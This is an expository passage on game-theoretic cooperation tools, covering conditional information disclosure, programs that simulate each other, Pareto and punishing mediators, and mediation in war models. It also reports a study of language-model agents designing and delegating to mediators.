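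This condition rules out the deal in the war example. If a strong country 2 gets 0.65 and a weak one gets 0.2, the weak one would like to pass for strong. Country 1 could remove the temptation by giving both types 0.6. It would then gain 0.2 whenever country 2 is strong, by avoiding a war, and lose 0.4 whenever country 2 is weak. Country 1 gains on average only if q is above 2/3, and in that case it offers 0.6 anyway. Making peace with a strong country only some of the time doesn't help, since this shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. So when q is below 2/3, commitments without proof can't reduce the risk of war while leaving each type of country 2, and country 1 on average, at least as well off as by default.

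With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, a weak country can't show the inspectors a strong army. It can refuse the inspection, but then it counts as having deviated and is punished. Their theorem doesn't require incentive compatibility because the model assumes evidence that nobody can fake, so it applies only where such evidence exists. Removing this requirement can bring a large gain. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which shows that efficiency and incentive compatibility can be incompatible when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them.

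Disclosure must also be conditional. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) study contracts written as texts in a formal language. Each text has a unique number, its Gödel code, and a contract can fix or restrict its author's action based on the codes of the other contracts. A technique from mathematical logic lets a contract refer to its own code, so two firms or states can each promise to cooperate with anyone who offers the matching contract. If nobody has private information, such contracts can sustain any outcome that gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself.

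Contracts that condition on each other achieve less when the parties have private information. If different types offer different contracts, anyone who reads the contracts can tell the types apart, including a party that doesn't intend to cooperate, and that party can make its own contract depend on what the others reveal. The parties could all offer the same contract whatever their types, but then their commitments couldn't depend on those types. Peters and Szentes also have to ensure that no type gains by offering another type's contract, since a contract doesn't prove anything about its author.

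In the war example, if country 2's contract revealed the location of its weak point, country 1 could write a contract that attacked there. Against a strong opponent that punished it with war, country 1 would get 0.2 from the war and another 0.2 from the attack. This total of 0.4 is more than the 0.35 it gets from the deal, so it would break the deal. With a conditional device, country 1 never learns the location, so it gets only 0.2 for deviating.

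| | Can parties prove their types? | Who learns them? | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | There are no private types | Nobody needs to | All that are feasible and individually rational |
| Forges | No | Nobody, with certainty | Those that are also incentive compatible |
| Peters and Szentes | No, but the choice of contract may reveal them | Everyone who reads the contract | A smaller set than Forges's, according to DiGiovanni and Clifton |
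| DiGiovanni and Clifton | Yes | Only parties with the prescribed device | All that are feasible and interim individually rational |

### Programs that simulate each other

The devices in the proof cooperate only with the exact devices they expect. If two developers wrote equivalent devices in different code, the devices would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program, ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, that judges other programs by what they do. ("SIR" stands for strategic information revelation.)

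It builds on ϵGroundedFairBot, which Oesterheld designed for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. That program cooperates outright with a small probability ϵ. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Each program further up the chain then copies that cooperation, so the original two cooperate as well.

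Private information makes this harder, because a program may be unable to compute what cooperation requires until it has the other parties' types. It therefore makes two decisions, each by simulating the other programs.

To decide whether to disclose, it does the following:

- With probability ϵ, it discloses its owner's type to everybody.
- Otherwise, it simulates the other programs. If all of them disclose and play their part of the target, it discloses to all of them.
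- If some don't, it discloses only to programs that disclose to it and join in the punishment. It also discloses to programs that disclose to it if the next level of simulation is about to cooperate outright.

To choose an action, the program first checks whether every other program discloses, and punishes if one doesn't. If all of them disclose, then with probability ϵ it plays its part of the target regardless of the simulations. With the remaining probability, it plays its part only if the others play theirs in the simulations.

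Each simulation starts several more, so if each made its own random choice about when to stop, the whole tree might never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having all programs at the same depth use the same random number. Each program can read the numbers for its own level and the next one, but not its depth, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. When the next level is about to cooperate outright, the program chooses its action using shortened versions of the others' disclosure programs, which stop when they try to start another simulation. Together, these measures ensure that the programs finish with probability 1.

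If every party submits this program, they all play the target with certainty. A party that submits something else can gain a little, because the others sometimes cooperate outright. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that it gains at most

δ = u((1 − ϵ)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff any party can get in the game. The punishment works unless the random numbers trigger outright cooperation at one of the first two levels, and the probability that they don't is (1 − ϵ)². With u = 1 and ϵ = 0.01, δ is about 0.02.

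A smaller ϵ makes the program harder to exploit but slower. The simulations are sure to end only once the shared random number falls below ϵ at two successive levels. This takes about 110 levels on average with ϵ = 0.1, where δ is about 0.23, and about 10,000 with ϵ = 0.01. The number of simulations can grow exponentially with depth, so running them all would be impractical unless the programs stored and reused each level's results. The theorem guarantees only that the programs finish eventually.

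The bound also covers only the deviator's gain. An honest party can still lose, because its program sometimes discloses outright to a deviator. In the war example with ϵ = 0.01, country 2 would reveal its weak point to a deviator about 1% of the time. If an attack followed each time, it would lose 0.003 on average, which is small compared with the 0.05 that a strong country gains from the deal. The risk would matter more if the secret were worth far more than the deal. The program also sometimes punishes another program that would have cooperated, because the shortened simulation stops too early to show this.

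### Keeping the secret out of the code

Unlike the abstract devices, programs that read each other's code can reveal private information before any condition applies. If an AI agent shares code that contains its private information, the other side can read that information and disclose nothing in return.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in modules, so that an agent could disclose the code that governs its strategy while hiding the code that contains its private information. This works only if the two can be separated. In the 2022 version, they note that a neural network may lack cleanly separated modules, in which case sharing its parameters could also expose exploitable information.

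DiGiovanni and Clifton's other suggestion is a sealed box where the agents place copies of themselves. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. They work out what each agent's device would do and report only the resulting actions and disclosures. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents. The agents and their copies, not a mediator, make all the strategic decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure computation and privacy-preserving smart contracts as possible ways to build such a box.

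Besides blocking forbidden messages, the box would have to check that each reported action depends only on information that the other side agreed to disclose. Otherwise, Country 1's copy could read where the weak point is and reveal it by reporting the action "attack the first place". The abstract model meets this requirement by definition, but a real box would have to enforce it on code that each country wrote.

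Each agent must also convince the other that the code it shared governs its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how to implement their program with machine learning, although they expect that learned strategies could replace some of the fixed steps. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. They present the model as an ideal standard, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities it requires.

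### When the target is a safe Pareto improvement

The folk theorem covers both good and bad agreements. The table compares some of them in the war example, with country 1's payoff first. The last column gives country 1's average payoff if it considers a strong and a weak opponent equally likely.

| | Country 2 is strong | Country 2 is weak | Country 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (low offer) | 0.2, 0.6 after a war | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 |
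| Split by chance of winning | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Replace only the war | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.575 |
| Extortion by country 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 |

All four rows, including the war, are equilibrium payoffs of the commitment game. In the second row, which is the target DiGiovanni and Clifton use, country 2 receives a share equal to its chance of winning. This is efficient, but it isn't an SPI on this default because country 1 does 0.1 worse against a weak opponent. Country 1 also does worse on average if it thinks a strong opponent is less likely than a weak one. The third row keeps the peaceful outcome and replaces only the war, so neither side does worse in either case.

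In the last row, country 2 does worse than by default whether it is strong or weak. Country 1 gets this result by committing to offer nothing and attack a random place unless country 2 submits the prescribed device. On average, country 1 would lose more from the attack than it gained, so the commitment is a threat in the ordinary sense. Country 2 can see the threat in full, because the devices conceal types but not commitments. Conditional disclosure keeps country 2's weak point from being found, but it does not stop country 1 from demanding an inspection under threat of attack.

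Withholding information can also be a threat. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) contains an example in which a sender knows something useful to a receiver in each of two rounds. The sender commits to staying silent in the second round unless the receiver does what the sender wants in the first. Their interests coincide in the second round, so silence would hurt them both.

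An SPI doesn't need such threats. Suppose the default is an equilibrium of the underlying game. Each type of each party is then already doing the best it can against the others' default strategies. If a target improves on that default, the devices can return to the default, without disclosing anything, whenever another party submits the wrong device. A deviator gets no more than its default payoff, so it has no reason to deviate. The same argument shows that any improvement on such a default is interim individually rational, so the folk theorem covers it even if it isn't incentive compatible. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that parties can sustain any SPI in equilibrium when the default gives each of them at least its secure payoff. Conditional disclosure extends this result to parties with secrets, as long as they can prove them.

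Returning to the default is also safer if the parties fail to agree on a target. Suppose country 1's device prescribes 0.65 for a strong opponent and country 2's device prescribes 0.7. With the punishments from the proof, each device treats the other side as a deviator. Country 1 offers nothing and attacks at random while country 2 rejects everything, so a strong country 2 gets 0.45 and country 1 gets 0.15. Both do worse than in the war they were trying to avoid. If the devices returned to the default, country 2 and country 1 would get 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that parties need to coordinate on a target or be flexible about it.

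In some cases, replacing the waste leaves the parties little to dispute. The 2022 version analyses an auction in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids. Each firm knows only its own valuation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its valuation s, and each bids s²/2. If the valuations are 0.8 and 0.5, the firms bid 0.32 and 0.125, so the winner gains 0.48 and the loser is down 0.125. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The winner gains almost 0.8 and the loser gets 0. The same firm wins as before, and both do better for every pair of different valuations, although whoever collects the bids receives less. This arrangement isn't incentive compatible, because the firm with the lower valuation would gain by overstating it.

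### Combining disclosure with renegotiation

A device with a fixed target improves on one particular default, but an SPI has to be an improvement whatever the parties would otherwise have done. If country 1 would have offered 0.6 by default, the deal in the third row of the table leaves country 1 worse off by 0.05 when country 2 is strong, and leaves country 2 worse off by 0.4 when country 2 is weak. A renegotiation program avoids this by working out the default outcome first and replacing it only if it is a conflict. Conditional disclosure could supply the private information needed for the replacement.

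No published work appears to combine the two. Macé and colleagues prove their results on renegotiation for games in which the parties know each other's payoffs and possible strategies. They believe that extending the results to incomplete information would be straightforward. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, renegotiation guarantees each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, but no more. In the scheduling game, this guarantee is the payoff of 1 that each assistant gets from slot 3. If payoffs were private, neither assistant could be sure which slots were efficient, so a program would need the other side's information, or a substitute for it, just to calculate the guarantee.

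In the war example, conditional disclosure can also change which offers the countries make and accept. Suppose they agree that if country 2 rejects an offer, it will disclose its type to country 1's device instead of fighting. A strong country 2 then gets 0.65, and a weak one gets the 0.2 it would have expected from war. For any given offer and reply, both sides do at least as well as before. But a rejection by a strong country 2 now leaves country 1 with 0.35 instead of 0.2, which makes the low offer less risky. If country 2's replies stay the same, the low offer is worth 0.8 − 0.45q to country 1, which is better than offering 0.6 whenever q is below 8/9, up from 2/3 without disclosure. So if q is 0.8, country 1 lowers its offer from 0.6 to 0.2, and a weak country 2 loses 0.4, even though the arrangement was meant to hurt nobody. A strong country 2 might also start rejecting 0.6, since it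 would get 0.65 after disclosure.

Participation independence would rule this out by holding country 1 to the offer it would have made to a non-participant. To check that country 1 had kept to that offer, country 2 would need to know what country 1 believed about country 2's strength and what offer that belief would have produced. Country 1's beliefs are therefore also private information, and a device that discloses only military strength and weak points doesn't reveal them.

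## Mediators that act for the parties

Parties that don't want to show each other their defaults can hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party that chooses actions for everyone who delegates to it. But a mediator that can hold them to agreements may also be able to make them carry out threats.

### Nash's umpire

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), John Nash extended his earlier bargaining model to disputes involving threats and included such a third party, an umpire. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, then states a demand. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, the umpire makes them carry out their threats, even if neither still wants to.

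Suppose Alice and Bob can share 10 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over disagreement, so each gets 5. Now suppose Alice declares that if the talks fail, she will do something that leaves her with −1 and Bob with −5. The same solution then gives Alice 7 and Bob 3. The threat moves 2 from Bob to Alice, even though she never has to carry it out. Without an umpire to enforce the threat, Bob could expect her to back down.

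In this example, Alice's share is 5 plus half the difference between her disagreement payoff and Bob's. Each side therefore looks for the threat that shifts this difference furthest in its own favour, even if carrying it out would lower its own payoff. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, explain that Nash defined cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. An umpire who enforced agreements but not threats would take away Alice's advantage.

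### A mediator that punishes outsiders

In later models, the parties choose whether to delegate to the mediator. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a version they credit to Monderer and Tennenholtz. The mediator publishes its full plan in advance, observes who has delegated, and then acts only for those parties.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it. If only one does, it defects for that player.

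| | Second delegates | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too, so both players delegating is an equilibrium. Both defecting without the mediator is still an equilibrium, because the outcome is the same if only one of them delegates.

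Punishment doesn't hurt the delegating player here, since they would have defected anyway. In other games it can hurt the delegators badly. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) defines a general Punishing Mediator, which maximises the total payoff if everybody delegates and otherwise uses the delegators to make the outsiders as badly off as possible. On a restaurant booking platform, if one customer chose their own restaurant, this mediator would send everyone else to the same place, so that customer and most of the others would probably not get a table.

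The punishment for staying out doesn't have to be this harsh. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, a mediator can sustain that outcome by reverting to the equilibrium whenever a player stays out. But whoever writes the mediator's plan has to know which equilibrium the players would otherwise reach, and an SPI is meant for cases where nobody knows this.

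The plan can also favor one party. In the game of Chicken from the first section, suppose the mediator dares for A and swerves for B if both delegate, and dares for A if only A delegates. Once A has delegated, B can get no more than 1, and A gets 5 if B gives in. The mediator then enforces A's threat, as Nash's umpire would.

### The Pareto Mediator

McAleer and colleagues propose a mediator that doesn't punish anyone. It works as follows:

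1. Each party submits an action and says whether it wants to delegate.
2. The mediator works out what each delegator would get if everyone simply played the submitted actions.
3. If at least two parties have delegated, it searches for other actions it could take for them that would leave each delegator at least as well off. It treats the outsiders' actions as fixed.
4. From these, it chooses the actions that give the delegators the highest total payoff.

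Let s be the submitted combination of actions and D the set of delegators. The mediator picks the combination s′ that maximises the sum of uᵢ(s′) over D, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every delegator i. The table shows the result in the same Prisoner's Dilemma when both players delegate.

| Submitted actions | Payoffs as submitted | Payoffs after mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
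| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the last row changes. In the second and third rows, every alternative would leave the defector worse off. The players do best by submitting "defect" and delegating, and the mediator then cooperates for both.

McAleer and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, delegating an action is never worse than playing it oneself. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator plays the submitted action. If both players delegate, the mediator can only choose actions that leave each of them at least as well off as the submitted actions would. They also prove that any pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in which both players delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any pure equilibrium of the original game.

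With three or more parties, a party can do better by not delegating to the mediator. Suppose three parties each hold 1 and can keep it or pay it into a fund, which doubles the payments and divides the result equally among all three. All three submit "keep". If all three delegate, the mediator pays in for everybody and each gets 2. If one stays out, the mediator still pays in for the other two, because this raises their payoffs from 1 to about 1.33. The outsider keeps its 1 and ends up with about 2.33, so a party that expects the other two to delegate does better by staying out.

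McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators in simulations with agents that learned by trial and error:

- **Random games:** The Punishing Mediator did as well as the Pareto Mediator with two players and two actions each. It did progressively worse as the number of players or actions grew, and in games with many actions few agents delegated to it.
- **Matching:** Agents were rewarded only if they picked each other as partners. The Pareto Mediator paired up delegators who had no match, and its advantage grew with the number of agents.
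- **Restaurants:** The mediator estimated diners' tastes from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were correct, the Pareto Mediator did almost as well as a planner who assigned everyone a restaurant. When private tastes outweighed the estimates, it did much better than the planner, because diners could choose for themselves.
- **Cleanup:** Two agents gathered apples, which stopped growing unless somebody cleaned a river. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time and never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator.

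The Punishing Mediator fails in Cleanup because an agent that tries delegating usually does so alone and then loses reward by punishing the other agent. This experiment used a simplified Pareto Mediator, which played a jointly trained policy that maximised total reward, without checking that each agent did at least as well as it would have under its own policy.

### Harsher submissions

The Pareto Mediator would be an SPI if the parties submitted the actions they would have taken without it. But as with renegotiation, the parties can be tempted to submit harsher actions because a clash would be less damaging.

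In Chicken, suppose both drivers delegate, and the mediator replaces a crash with an outcome that gives each driver 3. Every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, so the mediator also needs a rule for breaking ties. Each driver now does better by submitting "dare" than "swerve", getting 5 instead of 3 if the other submits "swerve" and 3 instead of 1 if the other submits "dare". So both submit "dare" and get 3. This is a large improvement if they would otherwise have crashed. But if A would have dared and B would have swerved without the mediator, A now gets 3 instead of 5.

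The mediator can even make extortion work where it would otherwise have failed. Suppose A owns something worth 30 to A and 31 to B. B can do A 100 of harm at a cost of 10 to itself, but can't commit to this in advance. A's payoff comes first:

| | B holds back | B does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| A hands it over | −30, 31 | −130, 21 |

Without a mediator, B always does better by holding back and A always does better by refusing, so both get 0. Suppose instead that both delegate, and A submits "refuse" while B submits "harm". These actions would give them −100 and −10, so the mediator looks for an outcome that is better for both. The payoffs total 0 if A keeps its property and B holds back, and 1 if A hands the property over, so the mediator hands it over.

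Neither party can do better by changing only its own submission, so this is an equilibrium. If A stayed out, it would suffer the harm. A has lost 30 to a threat that B could not have made credible alone. The theorem about total payoffs still holds, because 1 is more than 0. Nash's solution, with the submitted actions as the threats, would also give B the property. McAleer and colleagues point out that the mediator could maximise a different measure of welfare. If it maximised the payoff of the worse-off party, A would keep its property.

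A can protect itself in both examples by announcing beforehand that it won't delegate. In Chicken, if A is bound to dare, B has to swerve. In the extortion example, B no longer has a reason to submit "harm". This doesn't contradict the proof that delegating is never worse, because it holds the other side's submission fixed. Here B submits something harsher because A takes part, so B's submission lacks participation independence.

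The method from the desert example could restore it. Each party would let a representative choose the action to submit, and would pay the representative as if the mediator had not intervened. B's representative would then lose 10 by submitting "harm". If all parties delegate and their representatives choose as they would have without a mediator, the Pareto Mediator is an SPI, whichever measure of welfare it maximises. But each party would have to check how the others pay their representatives, which would require some of the openness that the mediator was meant to replace.

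### Language models that design their own mediators

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models would use mediators. They compared mediation with three other ways of supporting cooperation:

- **Contracts:** The players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.
- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
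- **Reputation:** The players change partners each round and see a partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma above and three other games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge the minimum. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common fund.

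The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposed a design. The agents then chose one by approval voting, with ties broken at random, and played the game under it. As with Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediators, the mediators' actions depended on which agents had delegated to them.

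The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| | Mixed group of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | Not measured |
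| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the gap between contracts and mediation comes from the Public Goods game, where contracts reached about 0.88 on this scale and mediation about 0.47. In the other three games they were within 0.05 of each other, with mediation slightly ahead in the Trust Game. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". The gap disappeared once the better-scoring models took over.

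Most of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everybody to delegate. The share was 80–89% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, and about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

These results are good evidence that capable models can design and use a mediator when they all want the same thing from it. They are weaker evidence about SPIs, because in each of the four games theory predicts a single default outcome and there is an obvious cooperative outcome to aim for. In Chicken, the drivers would disagree about which mediator to use, and each driver might vote only for a mediator that favoured them. The agents also had no default demands to inflate, because the mediators didn't take submitted actions into account.

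### Steering the choice of agents

A mediator can also intervene before any bargaining starts. Madmon and Tennenholtz argued in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (May 2026) that mediators should influence which AI agents people choose to represent them. They used existing data on bargaining between language models to build a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models. Limiting both to a set of Gemini models raised their total payoff in equilibrium by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers paid only if both sides followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total.

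A higher total payoff is not enough for an SPI, because one party can still end up worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties choose models for negotiating a contract, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. When the platform bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but that party's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can reduce a party's power, and suggest requiring, where the context calls for it, that nobody ends up worse off. The Pareto Mediator already has such a requirement, but it measures losses against the submitted actions, which the parties can manipulate.

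### What the mediator and the other side learn

Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator needs only a list of who has delegated, although whoever writes its plan must also know the payoffs. The Pareto Mediator needs every party's submitted action and an estimate of each delegator's payoffs. It still needs less information than a renegotiation program reads, because each party submits a single action instead of its whole default.

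The other side can't exploit a player's submission before the mediator acts, but may be able to infer it afterwards from its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who submits "defect" and delegates gets 3 if the other submitted "cooperate", 2 if the other submitted "defect" and delegated, and 1 if the other defected alone. Each player therefore learns exactly what the other did, which matters if they expect to bargain again.

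Neither mediator prevents a party from proving a threat by other means. A driver that visibly binds itself to daring can bypass the Pareto Mediator and still get 5, because the mediator does nothing when only one party delegates. The mediator could keep submissions sealed and issue no receipts, so that nobody could prove what they had submitted. That would not have protected A in the extortion example, because B's threat works as long as A expects it.

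A biased mediator can favour one side without breaking any rule. In Chicken, it could resolve every crash in B's favour and still maximise the total. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, a mediator could favour one side without paying anything. Two parties must choose the same format for their agents' messages. If both choose free-form language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, these payoffs are reversed. Each loses 2 if the formats differ. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any party that chooses free-form language when the other doesn't. Each party then does better with free-form language whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and the mediator never pays the bonus. Madmon and Tennenholtz present this as a cheap way to coordinate, but a mediator that preferred the second party could use the same method to make both choose the structured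 format.

If somebody captures the mediator, it may ignore its published plan, and a party that has already delegated can't take its decision back. The simulated diners could learn from experience to avoid a mediator that misjudged their tastes, but a party to a single dispute has no such opportunity. Secure hardware could make the plan harder to tamper with, but it wouldn't correct a plan that was biased from the start.

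The Pareto Mediator's choice also depends on where it gets its information about payoffs. In the extortion example, if B valued A's property at only 29, handing it over would reduce the total payoff, so the mediator would let A keep it. But if the mediator relied on B's own report, B could get the property by claiming to value it at 31.

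## Mediators that hold private information

Conditional disclosure requires proof, so it doesn't depend on the parties' honesty, but a party often can't prove how strong it is or what it would accept. In such cases, a mediator can hear each side in confidence and return only a recommendation. A mediator that relies on the parties' own reports must give them a reason to tell the truth.

### Honest reports

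The economist Roger Myerson gave this kind of mediation its standard form. Each party privately reports its type to the mediator. The mediator follows a published rule, which may involve chance, to turn the reports into a recommendation for each party. The parties can lie to the mediator and ignore its recommendations. The result is a communication equilibrium if no party can gain by lying, disobeying, or both when the others are honest and obedient.

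By Myerson's revelation principle, such mediators can reproduce any equilibrium of any other way of communicating. A mediator could ask each party for its type, work out what that type would have said and done in the original procedure, and recommend the resulting action. A party that lied about its type would get only what it could have got by imitating that other type in the original procedure. Since imitation didn't benefit it in equilibrium, lying to the mediator doesn't either. Direct talks can therefore never do better than the best mediator, and anyone looking for that mediator need only consider rules that make honesty worthwhile.

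Making honesty worthwhile can be expensive, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows for a buyer and a seller. Suppose the seller values a good at c and the buyer values it at v. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. Trade is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c. If they always traded in those cases, the average gain would be 1/6.

But a buyer with value v would then trade with probability v, and could pretend to have a slightly lower value. To keep buyers honest, the rule must give a buyer with value v an expected payoff of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers need another 1/6. The total of 1/3 is twice the expected gain from trade. So no rule can bring about every worthwhile trade unless an outsider pays the difference or somebody takes part against their will. The best rule without a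 subsidy lets the parties trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which captures about 84% of the possible gain.

A mediator may avoid this kind of limit if the parties don't fully know at the start what a settlement is worth to them. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, model a mediator who moves between the parties and helps each gradually learn this in private. They show that this staged procedure always allows an efficient settlement, unlike a static one.

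### How blurring prevents wars

In war, the private information is often military strength. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study two countries that dispute a prize worth 1. Each is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. War shrinks the prize to θ. If both countries are the same type, each expects θ/2 from war, while a strong country expects pθ against a weak one.

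Suppose that half of all countries are strong, that war destroys 30% of the prize, and that a strong country always beats a weak one. War then gives a strong country 0.7 against a weak opponent and 0.35 against a strong one, or 0.525 on average. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore turns down an equal split.

The countries could hold a peace conference where each announces its type. If only one is strong, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. Two weak countries split equally. Two strong countries would also like to split equally, but if they always did, weak countries would claim to be strong. An honest weak country gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.3 against a strong one, or 0.4 on average. A bluffer gets 0.7 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 0.5 if the conference succeeds and nothing if it fails. A weak country does as well by being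 honest only if the conference fails at least four times in five when both sides claim to be strong. The overall chance of war is therefore 20%.

A mediator who meets each country separately can do better:

| | Both strong | One strong, one weak | Both weak | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | Equal split 1/5 of the time, otherwise war | 0.7 to the strong, 0.3 to the weak | Equal split | 20% |
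| Mediator | Equal split 1/2 of the time, otherwise war | 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 5/8, otherwise an equal split | Equal split | 12.5% |
| Binding arbitrator | Equal split 1/2 of the time, otherwise war | 0.625 to the strong, 0.375 to the weak | Equal split | 12.5% |

The mediator sometimes recommends an equal split to a strong country facing a weak one. If the strong country knew its opponent was weak, it would fight and get 0.7. But it receives the same recommendation when its opponent is strong, so it infers only a 3/7 probability that the opponent is weak. Fighting is then worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the mediator's offer, so the strong country accepts.

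This blurring raises an honest weak country's payoff from 0.4 to 0.4375. Weak countries then have less incentive to bluff, so the mediator needs fewer wars between strong countries to deter bluffing.

The arbitrator in the last row can enforce its decisions on countries that agree to take part, so it orders the strong country to accept 0.625. The mediator's two recommendations also average 0.625, which is why Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator without enforcement power prevents exactly as many wars as the arbitrator.

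### When a mediator does better than direct talks

Two ratios determine whether the mediator helps. Let λ = q/(1 − q) be the odds that a country is strong, and let

γ = (pθ − 1/2) / (1/2 − θ/2).

The numerator is what a strong country gains by fighting a weak one instead of splitting equally, and the denominator is what it loses by fighting another strong one. If λ is at least γ, strong opponents are so common that everyone accepts an equal split without a mediator. When λ is below γ, Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator does strictly better than direct talks if γ is below 1 or λ is above γ/2.

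In the example, γ is 4/3, so the mediator helps if between 40% and about 57% of countries are strong. In this range, the chance of war is γλ/((2 + γ)(1 + λ)) with direct talks and λ(γ − λ)/((1 + γ − λ)(1 + λ)) with a mediator. Both are 16% at the lower end. Near the upper end, direct talks lead to war about 23% of the time, while mediated talks almost never do.

When γ is below 1, war is very costly relative to what a strong country can win by it. A strong country might then pretend to be weak, and attack if the recommendation reveals that its opponent really is weak. The mediator guards against this by sometimes recommending an unequal split to two weak countries, so that a country that reports weakness can't be sure whether its opponent is strong or weak.

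The mediator must also be able to commit to quitting. When it quits after both countries report being strong, each can infer that the other is strong, and both would prefer an equal split to the war that follows. If they expected to agree on an equal split anyway, a weak country would get 0.5625 by claiming to be strong and 0.4375 by reporting honestly. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

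Fey and Ramsay (2010) reach a much more pessimistic result. In *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, they prove that a mediator that knows only what the disputants tell it can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's biases and procedures, as long as each side can always choose war over a settlement.

The two results differ because of what the countries keep private. In Fey and Ramsay's model, it is the cost of fighting, a country's resolve, or how much it values the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 and lose 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 would lose either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, so its expected payoff from war is 0.5 if its costs are low and 0.1 if they are high. Country 1 can offer 0.5 and keep 0.5 in peace. If it offers 0.1, only a high-cost country 2 accepts,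 so country 1 keeps 0.9 half the time and gets 0.3 from war the other half, for an average of 0.6. It therefore makes the low offer, and half of these disputes end in war. A high-cost country 2 would like country 1 to think its costs are low, and it has the same reason to lie to a mediator.

Blurring can't help here because each country already knows exactly what war is worth to it, without needing to know the other's costs. But when strength is private, a country's prospects in war depend on its opponent's hidden strength, so a mediator can change what the country will accept by controlling what it learns about that strength.

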